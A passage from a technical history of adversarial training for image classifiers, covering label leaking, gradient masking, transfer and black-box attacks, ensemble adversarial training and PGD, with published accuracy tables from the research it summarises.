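They also drew a new ε for every training image, between 0 and 16/255, with small values more common than large ones, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. They reported this failure without analyzing it, but it bears on the linearity hypothesis. If the loss were linear between the clean image and the attacked one, a network with a low loss at both ends would also have a low loss everywhere in between. A network that resists a large step but fails on a smaller one in the same direction has a loss that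 rises and then falls again.

The method worked very well against the attack used in training. Accuracy under the least-likely-class step rose from 29.5% to 73.9% at ε = 16/255, four times the budget now usual for ImageNet, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. Adversarial training had improved clean accuracy on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that it acts as a regularizer, which helps when a model overfits a small dataset but hurts when the model already struggles to fit its training images, as on ImageNet.

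Larger networks gained more from adversarial training. Robustness rose steadily as the number of filters in every layer increased from half to twice the original, and the networks with twice as many filters were nearly as accurate under single-step attacks as on clean images. As in 2014, training on random noise did not improve robustness.

Training on any one of their main single-step attacks also gave robustness to the others. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, later offered a reason. In CIFAR-10 networks, the loss gradient at an image perturbed by FGSM was close to the gradient at the same image perturbed by a least-likely-class step, so training on either attack has a similar effect on the loss.

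### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with FGSM itself, it correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images that FGSM had attacked at ε = 8/255. A perfect attack could never raise accuracy, because the ball around an image includes the image itself, so the attacker can always leave it unchanged.

| Attack used for training and testing | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
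|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely-class step | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label. Because FGSM takes only one step, the pattern is simple and predictable, and over thousands of training examples the network can learn to infer the label from it. This also works at test time, because the evaluator again gives the attack the correct label. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label. It also disappeared under multi-step attacks, presumably because their patterns are more varied and harder to predict.

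Formally, the label of an image has leaked if the model classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but misclassifies it when the attack did not. Such cases are easy to count, but they include any image on which the label-based attack is weaker, whether or not the network has learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

By this count, the MNIST network from the 2014 paper leaked labels too. Kurakin and colleagues found the most leaking at ε = 0.3, where it affected 79 of the 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed it because the attack caused far more errors than that.

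They advised researchers not to evaluate robustness with FGSM or any other single-step attack that uses the true label. The simplest substitute is to run FGSM with the label that the model predicts. CleverHans, a standard software library of attacks, adopted this advice, and its FGSM function uses the model's predictions by default to avoid label leaking. But when the model classifies an image correctly, the predicted label is the true label, so both versions of FGSM produce the same perturbation. The substitution removes the impossible scores by stopping the attack from correcting the model's mistakes, but it doesn't make the attack stronger on correctly classified images, which matter most for robustness.

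Na and colleagues found the same effect in networks that had never trained on a label-based attack. They followed the ImageNet recipe on CIFAR-10, with the least-likely-class step, and a 110-layer network classified 92.3% of clean images correctly but 95.2% of FGSM images at ε = 16/255. The network had had no chance to learn FGSM's pattern directly. (It may have learned something similar. With only ten classes, the least likely one says a good deal about the correct one.)

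They explained the effect by the shape of the loss. For 128 test images, they measured the correlation between the input gradient at the clean image and the gradient at points farther along the FGSM direction. If the loss were linear, the two gradients would be identical. In adversarially trained networks, the correlation dropped quickly, faster than along a random direction, and became slightly negative between about 1/255 and 3/255. Where it is negative, going farther in the original direction tends to lower the loss, so a larger FGSM step can leave the network more accurate than a smaller one. On this view, label leaking is a natural result of single-step training, even if the network doesn't read labels. The evidence is only suggestive, since the negative correlation was small and they measured it on 20-layer networks, while the 95.2% came from a 110-layer one.

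The two explanations are compatible. The gradient guarantees that the loss rises at the start of an FGSM step, so if the loss ends lower than it was at the clean image, it must have started falling along the way, whether or not a learned pattern is the reason. So when a network misclassifies a clean image but correctly classifies the FGSM version, the linear approximation is wrong even about the direction in which the loss changes. The idea that networks infer labels from perturbations reappeared in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023), which proposed it as a cause of the sudden collapse of robustness during training.

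### Defeat by iterative attacks

Kurakin and colleagues had introduced two multi-step attacks in their July paper. The basic iterative method applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step size α, and after each step it clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

They set α to 1/255 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε measured in levels out of 255, which gives 20 steps at ε = 16/255. That is enough to reach the edge of the ball while keeping the computation manageable. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Mądry and colleagues later pointed out that the method is equivalent to PGD in the ℓ∞ ball. The other attack, the iterative least-likely-class method, takes the same small steps toward the class with the lowest predicted probability.

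Kurakin and colleagues ran both on the network they had trained on single-step adversarial examples. The table shows its accuracy alongside that of an ordinary network.

| Attack | Ordinary, ε = 2/255 | Trained, ε = 2/255 | Ordinary, ε = 16/255 | Trained, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely-class, single step | 30.8% | 73.5% | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Least-likely-class, iterative | 23.3% | 29.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
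| Basic iterative method | 31.4% | 30.0% | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The iterative least-likely-class attack at ε = 16/255 reduced the adversarially trained network to 1.5% accuracy and the ordinary network to 0.7%. Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Nearly all the robustness gained from adversarial training was against single-step attacks.

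At ε = 2/255, the iterative attack takes only two or three steps and moves no pixel by more than two levels. Compared with a single-step attack at the same ε, it reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by a further 7.5 percentage points and the trained network's by a further 44. So at this distance the ordinary network's loss was close enough to linear for one step to cause most of the drop in accuracy, and training had made a single step much worse at finding damaging perturbations. This would be expected if training had made the loss more curved near each image without lowering it throughout the ball.

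The linear explanation also only partly fits the ordinary network's results. On a linear model, a larger step in the same direction always does more damage. Here, making the single step eight times as large lowered accuracy only from 30.8% to 29.5%, while 20 small steps within the larger size limit lowered it to 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a similar plateau under FGSM, and attributed it to the attack adding what amounts to noise of size ε, whereas iterative attacks find much finer perturbations. The undefended network was thus far from linear over a distance of 16/255, even though a single gradient step fooled it most of the time.

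Kurakin and colleagues combined adversarial training with several more strongly curved activation functions, which should have helped if excess linearity were the main problem. The most effective was a variant of the rectified linear unit whose output shrinks again for large inputs. It raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack from 30.2% to 47.0% at ε = 2/255, but only from 1.6% to 2.4% at 16/255. It also lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points and accuracy under the single-step attack by seven to ten. Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped in 2014 that better optimization would make strongly nonlinear networks trainable. These networks did train, but the iterative attack still made them misclassify nearly every image at ε = 16/255.

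### Training on iterative examples

The obvious response was to train on the iterative attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues tried this. At ε = 16/255, each attacked image took 20 gradient computations instead of one. The networks did not become robust, and their accuracy on clean images dropped significantly, though the paper gives no figures for these runs. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that resisting such a large class of inputs might require much larger models. The following year, Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work on smaller images and found that it needed large networks.

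Na and colleagues looked for a method that needed less computation. They generated iterative examples once, on a network that had already undergone single-step adversarial training, and mixed them into the training of a new network along with fresh single-step examples. They called this cascade adversarial training. They also penalized the distance between the network's internal representations of a clean image and its attacked version, measured just before the final layer.

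On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, the ImageNet recipe gave 9.2% accuracy under the basic iterative method. Cascade training raised this to 33.4%, and the penalty brought it to 42.5%. Meanwhile, accuracy under FGSM at 16/255 fell from 95.2% to 69.1%, so the network with the highest single-step accuracy was the least robust to the iterative attack.

On MNIST, which was easier, the ImageNet recipe alone gave 60.2% accuracy under the basic iterative method at ε = 0.3, and adding the penalty raised it to about 89% without training on any iterative examples. Tests on MNIST alone could reasonably have suggested that single-step training was close to working.

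### Were the networks safe from outsiders?

Kurakin and colleagues still thought their defense had a practical use against transfer attacks. They measured how well adversarial examples transfer between four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting weights, a third copy with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. For each pair, they counted how many of the adversarial examples that fooled the first network also fooled the second.

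At ε = 16/255, 47% to 59% of FGSM examples transferred to other networks, compared with 30% to 46% for the basic iterative method and 9% to 15% for the iterative least-likely-class method. The attacks that were best at fooling the network they targeted transferred least, perhaps because many small steps fit the perturbation too closely to one network's weights. Kurakin and colleagues inferred that adversarial training offered indirect protection against black-box attackers, because the attacks that defeated the trained network rarely transferred, and it could resist the single-step attacks that did.

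The experiment didn't test that inference, because none of the four networks was adversarially trained. Nobody had attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network with examples from another model. The adversarially trained network's 73.9% accuracy was for single-step examples computed from its own gradients. If those gradients were misleading, a single step computed from another model's gradients might do much more damage. The 2014 paper had already reported a small difference of this kind on MNIST.

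Na and colleagues ran the missing test on CIFAR-10 in 2017, with 20-layer networks at ε = 16/255. An adversarially trained network kept 81.5% accuracy against FGSM examples computed on itself, but only 66.7% against FGSM examples from an ordinary network. A single-step attack could therefore do more damage when computed on an undefended substitute than on the model itself, and other researchers reported the same pattern on ImageNet that year. Iterative examples did transfer when they came from a second adversarially trained network, reducing accuracy to 28.5%, while those from an ordinary network left it at 55.8%.

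## 2017: gradient masking and transfer attacks

### Substitute models and hidden gradients

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name gradient masking for defenses that hide useful gradients from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. One of its examples was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The classifier's output is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the class boundaries, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier still fool the original.

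Their own attack needs no gradient from its target. The attacker starts with a small set of images, gets the target's labels for them, and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then shifts each image in the direction that most changes the substitute's output for that image's label, gets the target's labels for the new images, and retrains the substitute. After a few rounds, the substitute's class boundaries roughly match the target's, and the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute. Using 800 queries and ε = 0.3, Papernot and colleagues made an MNIST classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of the attacked digits, and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%.

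In a survey later that year, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel, Sinha and Wellman explained why masking can't stop such an attack. A defense may make a network's output almost constant in a tiny neighborhood of each training image, so the gradient there is close to zero, but the network still misclassifies inputs a little farther out. The substitute doesn't have the defense, so its gradient still points toward those inputs. This is how Papernot and colleagues defeated defensive distillation, which smooths a network by training it on another network's class probabilities. Distillation blocked FGSM examples computed on the defended network but not those computed on a substitute.

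Papernot and colleagues also tested adversarial training. They first tried to imitate it on Google's service, where they could only add large batches of adversarial examples occasionally, and the resulting classifier misclassified every attacked digit. So they trained their own MNIST networks on fresh FGSM examples after each ordinary batch, using two perturbation budgets. They then attacked each network with FGSM examples computed on the network itself and on a substitute. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

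| Training ε | Attack ε | Computed on the network itself | Computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

At a training budget of 0.15, the substitute's examples did far more damage than the network's own. The 2014 paper had reported the same reversal with a much smaller gap, 19.6% for the transferred examples against 17.9% for the network's own. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training on small perturbations only masks the gradient, while training on larger ones gives real protection against black-box attacks. The evidence for that protection was weak, because every attack in the table is FGSM and the 1.31% shows only that single steps from one substitute didn't work. In the two rows with a training budget of 0.15, the attacker's budget was also at least twice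 the training budget.

### Two kinds of minimum

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that single-step adversarial training can unintentionally produce gradient masking. Two of its coauthors, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had also coauthored the ImageNet defense whose weaknesses it exposed.

Adversarial training is supposed to minimize the highest loss in the ball around each image. Single-step training minimizes the loss at one point, the one where FGSM lands. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a sufficiently flexible network can bring that loss close to zero in at least two ways. In a robust network, the loss is low throughout the ball:

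L(x_FGSM) ≈ max over the ball of L ≈ 0

In what they called a degenerate minimum, the loss is low where FGSM lands and high somewhere else:

L(x_FGSM) ≪ max over the ball of L

The training loss is the same in both cases, so nothing in the objective favors the robust network.

Networks can end up in the degenerate minimum because the weights determine both how the network classifies the attacked image and the gradient used to produce that image. A change to the weights can therefore lower the training loss by weakening the attack. Tramèr and colleagues compared this with reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective through behavior that its designers didn't intend. Here the formal objective is a low loss on FGSM images, but the designers wanted robustness.

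"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" does not prove how often gradient descent ends in the degenerate minimum. Each update treats the current perturbation as fixed, so gradient descent doesn't directly optimize for a weaker attack. It could plausibly still produce one because each update lowers the loss more at the corner of the ball where FGSM has just landed than elsewhere. The gradient at the clean image keeps most of its signs from one update to the next, so FGSM keeps landing near the same corner. Eventually the loss may rise slightly near the clean image and then fall toward that corner. The attack then finds harmless points, and training does little to lower the loss at the dangerous ones.

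### An illustration with one pixel

An invented example with a single pixel shows how a gradient can mislead. Let t be the change to the pixel as a fraction of the budget, so that t runs from −1 to 1, and suppose that the loss is

L(t) = 1 + 0.1t − t³

The slope of the loss is 0.1 − 3t². At the clean image, where t = 0, this is 0.1, so FGSM raises the pixel by the whole budget, to t = 1. A linear loss would be 1.1 there. The actual loss is 0.1, far lower than on the clean image, because it starts falling once t passes about 0.18. The loss is highest at the opposite end, t = −1, where it is 1.9.

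When the network trains on FGSM images, the training objective includes only the loss of 0.1. A network with a loss of 0.1 at every t would be robust, unlike this one, but would do no better on that objective.

Taking two half-steps doesn't help. The first goes from 0 to 0.5, where the slope is −0.65, so the second goes back to 0. Very small steps from 0 would get stuck near t = 0.18, where the loss is only 1.01.

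Suppose the attacker instead takes the first half-step in a random direction, with equal chances of reaching 0.5 or −0.5. At −0.5 the slope is also −0.65, and following it for another half-step leads to −1, the worst point. From 0.5 the attack returns to 0, as before. This attack therefore succeeds half the time while computing only one gradient. The original attack computes two and never succeeds, because the gradient at the clean image leads it to 0.5.

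### How misleading the ImageNet network's gradients were

Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step examples in 2016. They trained a second network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way, using the least-likely-class step with a budget of 16/256.

They first measured what fraction of the maximum loss in the ball the single step reached. Nobody can compute that maximum, so they used the loss from an iterative attack instead. On 1,000 test images, the single step reached an average of 19% of that loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, adversarial training lowered the ratio from 17% to 8%. The paper describes the single step as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, but a smaller percentage here clearly means a weaker step. The true ratios may be lower, because the iterative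 attack may have missed the maximum too.

They also compared the directions of the single-step and iterative perturbations by measuring the cosine between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the loss were linear, both attacks would move to the same corner and the cosine would be 1. It was 0.13 on the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. An Inception v3 image has 268,203 values, so the cosine between two random perturbations would typically be about 0.002. The value of 0.13 is far higher than that, but it is still far enough below 1 to be hard to reconcile with a strong version of the linearity hypothesis, even for a network without adversarial training.

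A third measurement ruled out the possibility that single-step training hid the gradient by making it nearly zero, as distillation does. The average size of the input gradient instead rose from 0.10 to 0.17, but following the gradient was a poor way to find points of high loss. Plots of the loss around individual images showed sharp bends close to the clean image, where the gradient poorly reflected the larger landscape. The gradient could grow even though half-clean, half-FGSM training approximates a penalty on its size, because that approximation holds only when ε is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear.

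The measurements don't depend on label leaking, since the least-likely-class step doesn't use the true label. In their MNIST experiments, Tramèr and colleagues ran FGSM with the predicted label to avoid leaking, and masking still appeared. On one ordinary convolutional network, FGSM reached 17% of the achievable loss before adversarial training and 0%, to the nearest percentage point, afterward. On a network with only fully connected layers, this share fell from 49% to 16%. Tramèr and colleagues thought this network was less prone to the degenerate minimum because it stayed close to linear.

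Masking also varied from image to image. To measure the space of adversarial examples around an image, Tramèr and colleagues looked for as many perturbations as possible that were all at right angles to one another and all fooled the network. They worked out how closely k such perturbations can follow the gradient g when every pixel moves by ε. The best possible average for the product of g with each perturbation is

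ε‖g‖₁ / √k

With k = 100 and a linear loss, each perturbation should therefore raise the loss a tenth as much as FGSM does. Their construction reaches this limit using regular Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of +1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to each other and have equal sums. Each perturbation comes from repeating one row across the image and multiplying it by the gradient's signs.

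They tried up to 100 directions on each of 500 correctly classified images. For the ordinary Inception v3, they found more than 50 adversarial directions on 30% of the images. For the adversarially trained network, they found none on about 80% of the images at budgets of 10/256 and above, but at least 90 on most of the rest. An image with no adversarial directions found may still be vulnerable, because the method searches only along the gradient, and masking makes the gradient useless for this search. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) later argued for treating masking in general as a matter of degree, and proposed several ways to measure it that require little computation.

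### A borrowed gradient does more damage

Kurakin and colleagues expected their network to withstand attacks from outsiders. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images by computing single-step examples on each of five networks and applying them to all five. The table gives the error rates for three of the target networks.

| Examples computed on | Ordinary Inception v4 | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained Inception v3 |
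|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v4 | 60.2% | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 39.2% | 69.6% | 35.6% |
| Trained Inception v3 | 31.1% | 36.4% | 26.6% |

The trained network misclassified 26.6% of the examples computed on itself and 36.3% of those from Inception v4. Since it also misclassified 22.0% of clean images, its own gradient added fewer than 5 percentage points of error, while Inception v4's added about 14. Examples from each of the other four networks caused more errors than those computed on the trained network itself. As expected, both ordinary networks in the table made the most errors on examples computed on themselves.

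Adversarial training provided some protection against transfer attacks. Examples from Inception v4 fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 36.3% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the ordinary version. This improvement of 7.5 percentage points was much smaller than the 43-point improvement in the white-box test.

The trained network's examples were also weak against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3. This is evidence that training had weakened the attack as well as making the network more resistant to it. If the network had only learned to recognize and resist the FGSM pattern, its examples would have fooled other networks as often as before. Instead, the perturbations were less harmful to all the networks because the gradient contained less information about which changes lead to a misclassification.

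Adversarial training can also make a network's examples transfer better. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary ImageNet networks with networks trained by "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times and uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. Examples from the adversarially trained networks reduced average accuracy to 26.58% on ordinary targets and 13.16% on adversarially trained targets, compared with 32.88% and 48.09% for examples from ordinary networks. The paper used a multi-step attack designed for transfer, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2017. But the effect was in the opposite direction, which fits the idea that the 2017 networks produced weak examples because their gradients were misleading, and that a truly robust network has gradients that are useful for attacking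 other networks.

### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading bends in the loss lie close to the clean image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues added a random step to FGSM and called the result R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α·sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

The first line moves every pixel up or down by α at random. The second computes the gradient at the new position and moves every pixel by the remaining ε − α. The attack still computes only one gradient, and no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value. They set α to ε/2, so a pixel changes by the full ε if its two moves are in the same direction and returns to its original value if they are in opposite directions.

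If the loss were linear, this would be a foolish attack. The random step would on average add nothing, and the gradient step would be half as long, so the expected rise in the loss would be half of what FGSM achieves. Yet the random version did better on all five ImageNet networks, including the three without adversarial training. (These figures use the least-likely-class version of each attack.)

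| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained Inception v3 | Ordinary Inception ResNet v2 | Trained Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Random half-step, then gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

On the trained Inception v3, adding a random step before the gradient step raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps, which take twice as much computation, raised it only to 58.3%. So a random direction was a better first step than the network's own gradient, as in the one-pixel example. This was true only of that network. On the trained Inception ResNet v2, as on the ordinary networks, two gradient steps caused more errors than a random step followed by one gradient step.

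The gains on the ordinary networks suggest that the loss is generally less smooth close to an image than farther away, even without adversarial training. They are small compared with the 38-point jump on the adversarially trained Inception v3, but they are consistent with the low cosine.

The random step makes an attack less effective against other networks. When Tramèr and colleagues computed examples on Inception v4, the trained Inception v3 misclassified 31.4% of those made with the random step, compared with 36.3% of those made with the plain single step. With the random step, every network made the most errors on examples computed on that same network, so the reversal that had revealed the masking disappeared.

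Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) extended the idea in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* by averaging the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the image before each step of a multi-step attack. They argued that even networks trained on multi-step attacks can be in a degenerate minimum if the attacker uses a ball of a different shape. An MNIST network trained with PGD in the ℓ∞ ball had 92.8% accuracy under ordinary PGD in an ℓ2 ball, and 0.0% under their attack in the same ball. They didn't observe this on CIFAR-10, and the ℓ2 budget was large enough that they expected objections to it.

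### Randomness during training

A random step that exposes masking during an attack might also prevent it during training. Tramèr and colleagues had some reason to hope so. They had trained several MNIST networks with FGSM at ε = 0.3, and only one showed none of the usual symptoms of masking. That network had a layer of input dropout, which sets a random selection of pixels to zero at each training step. It misclassified 11.6% of its own FGSM examples, 11.1% when the random step was added, and at most 8.9% of the FGSM examples from other networks. When they retrained it without dropout, its error on its own FGSM examples was 4.3%, but adding the random step raised the error to 40.6%.

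The network with dropout looked worse under plain FGSM but was much more robust to the random version. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that randomly selecting pixels makes the training perturbations more varied, much as a random start would. Dropout did little for their other architectures and slowed training considerably. They didn't try it on ImageNet, where other researchers had found that input dropout substantially lowers accuracy.

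They then trained an MNIST network directly on R+FGSM examples for 100 epochs. It classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly but had only 18.0% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. So a random start was not enough to prevent the problem, and the network had again become good at resisting its training attack and little else. (In a note added to the paper in 2020, they acknowledged later work in which a similar attack did produce robust networks once the researchers had tuned the sizes of its two steps.)

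Robustness is easy to obtain on MNIST, so it is striking that single-step training with a random start failed to find even a solution as simple as rounding every pixel to black or white. More than 80% of the pixels in an average digit are already completely black or white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8 of the range. If an attack can change each pixel by at most 0.3, rounding therefore undoes almost all of it. Tramèr and colleagues added rounding to an ordinary network and, without any adversarial training, got at most 11.4% error under an iterative white-box attack, about as good as the multi-step training of Mądry and colleagues. This robustness was fragile in both networks. Rotating the digits by 20 degrees before the attack reduced their accuracy to 65%, although they misclassified fewer than 5% of rotated digits without an attack.

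### Training on other networks' examples

The network can reach the degenerate minimum because it generates its own adversarial examples during training. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which generates many of the examples with other, already trained networks. Those networks' weights are fixed, so the new network can't weaken their examples and can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so these should still be reasonably effective against the new one.

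For each batch, the algorithm randomly picks either the network in training or one of the fixed networks, computes single-step examples on it, and replaces half of the images with them. The examples therefore come from the network in training in a third of the batches when there are two fixed networks, and in a quarter when there are three. The fixed networks' gradients never change, so researchers can compute them once in advance, and an average batch then takes less computation than in ordinary single-step training. But the Inception v3 networks needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the 2016 network, partly because the examples were harder and the batches smaller.

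To imitate an outside attacker, Tramèr and colleagues generated 20 sets of adversarial examples from three networks that were not used in training. They used single-step attacks, with and without a random start, and multi-step attacks, and recorded the highest error that any set caused.

| Network and training | Clean error | Error under its own single step | Worst transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
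| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

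Ensemble training reduced Inception v3's worst transfer error from 40.8% to 34.0%, and Inception ResNet v2's from 34.5% to 27.0%. It also slightly raised the error on clean images. Adding a third fixed network lowered Inception v3's worst transfer error by only another 0.6 points, and raised its error under single-step attacks computed on the model itself by 13 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that taking examples from a network that training couldn't influence mattered more than the variety of the examples.

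The results on MNIST were less uniform. One convolutional network's worst transfer error fell from 29.3% to 17.2% with one fixed network and to 14.5% with three. The fully connected network's worst transfer error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one fixed network but fell to 29.8% with three.

They also gave a theoretical reason to expect protection against attackers not seen in training, based on domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and used on another. If the network does well on examples from the fixed networks, its loss on a future attacker's examples exceeds its training loss by at most the sum of two quantities. One shrinks as the training set grows, and the other measures how different the new attacker is from the training ones. The guarantee is therefore useful only against attackers similar to those in training, so it would not cover a much better transfer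 attack.

### More honest gradients, but little white-box robustness

Ensemble training reduced the masking, making the network's gradient reasonably useful to an attacker. On Inception v3, a single step reached 7% of the achievable loss after single-step training, 13% after ensemble training with two fixed networks, and 18% with three, compared with 19% for an ordinary network. Two gradient steps again did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step.

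The ensemble-trained networks had error rates about as high as the 2016 network's under iterative attacks and single-step attacks with a random start, though Tramèr and colleagues left the figures out of the paper. Removing most of the gradient masking had therefore not removed the adversarial examples. They accepted this because their goal was to defend against attackers without access to the network. Such attackers could use these attacks only if the resulting examples transferred from another network, and in 2017 they transferred poorly.

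The competition that Google Brain organized for NIPS 2017, a major machine-learning conference, tested the defense against attacks from competing outside teams. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), teams submitted either attacks or defenses, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense on ImageNet-like images with perturbation budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. A defense's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

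The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 ranked first among 70 defenses in the opening development round, scoring 95.3% against 89.9% for the next best. The images were easy, and the network classified 97.9% of the unaltered ones correctly. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights. In the final round the same network, now a baseline for the other teams, came 56th with a score of 77.3%, and the most damaging attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%.

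That attack probably used the published weights. The winning attack team, for example, computed its perturbations on eight networks together, including all three ensemble-trained ones from the paper. It also used momentum, which blends the gradients from earlier steps into each new one, so the perturbation fits those eight networks less closely and transfers better to others.

The published network was still a useful component. Most of the top defenses in the final round built on it, including the runner-up, which randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it and scored 92.4%. The winner scored 95.3% using a separate network to remove perturbations from the image, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under the worst attack. A team that randomly altered each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network had the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%. It placed 24th because the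 organizers ranked teams by average performance.

Kurakin and colleagues wrote in their report on the competition that adversarial training tends to learn gradient masking inadvertently instead of moving the boundaries between classes, and that an ensemble could largely overcome this. The protection against transfer attacks didn't last. By April 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues added their note, the strongest transfer attack reduced their best network's accuracy to 22% at ε = 16/255. The strongest of their own 20 attacks in 2017 had reduced it to 73%. By then, researchers had made multi-step training work on ImageNet as well, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote that it had superseded their method against both white-box and black-box attacks.

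## 2017 to 2019: training on multi-step attacks

Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on iterative attacks in 2016, but the networks gained no robustness. In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues got the same idea to work on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They began with the inner maximization, the search for the point in the ball with the highest loss. If an attack reliably gets close to that maximum, a network can no longer do well in training just by causing the attack to produce a harmless point. Much of their paper is therefore about whether PGD gets close enough.

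### The PGD attack, step by step

For each training image x, the algorithm first picks a random point in the ball:

x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly between −ε and ε

It then repeats the following update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Apart from the random start, this is the basic iterative method of 2016 with step size α, and the projection Π is the clipping that keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. (The formula in the paper has x instead of xₜ inside the gradient. Taken literally, every step would go in the same direction, and the extra steps would be pointless.)

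Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. A pixel with an original value of 100 can then end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient's sign is positive every time, the pixel moves to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, then stops at the limit of 108. If the sign flips partway, the pixel turns back, which is impossible in FGSM's single step. Seven steps cover 14 of the 16 levels between the two limits, so a pixel can cross most of its allowed range from a bad start. On MNIST they used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, which cover two thirds of the range.

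The weight update uses only the final attacked images, not clean ones. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running the attack from several starts per image during training, because each image gets a new start in the next pass through the data.

### Many peaks of similar height

A deep network's loss can have many separate peaks inside the ball, and a gradient method climbs whichever one it starts near. Earlier researchers had concluded that the inner problem was intractable and settled for a linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the choice of peak matters. For both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, they took five images from each dataset and ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising.

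For each image, PGD runs from different starting points ended with tightly clustered losses, with no outliers. The peaks they reached were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and their directions from the image were nearly perpendicular. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So PGD finds a different perturbation from each start, but they are about equally harmful.

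They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks. They compared this with cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power. They also admitted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Repeated runs of PGD can't rule this out, since a peak that is hard to reach from one random start is probably hard to reach from most of them. The best check came later from AutoAttack, which includes a search without gradients. It put the robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network less than two percentage points below their own PGD figure.

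The experiment is also evidence against linearity. If the loss were linear, its only peak would be at the corner where FGSM lands. Mądry and colleagues instead found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image (their dot product with it was negative), and larger perturbations matched the gradient less well.

### What Danskin's theorem allows

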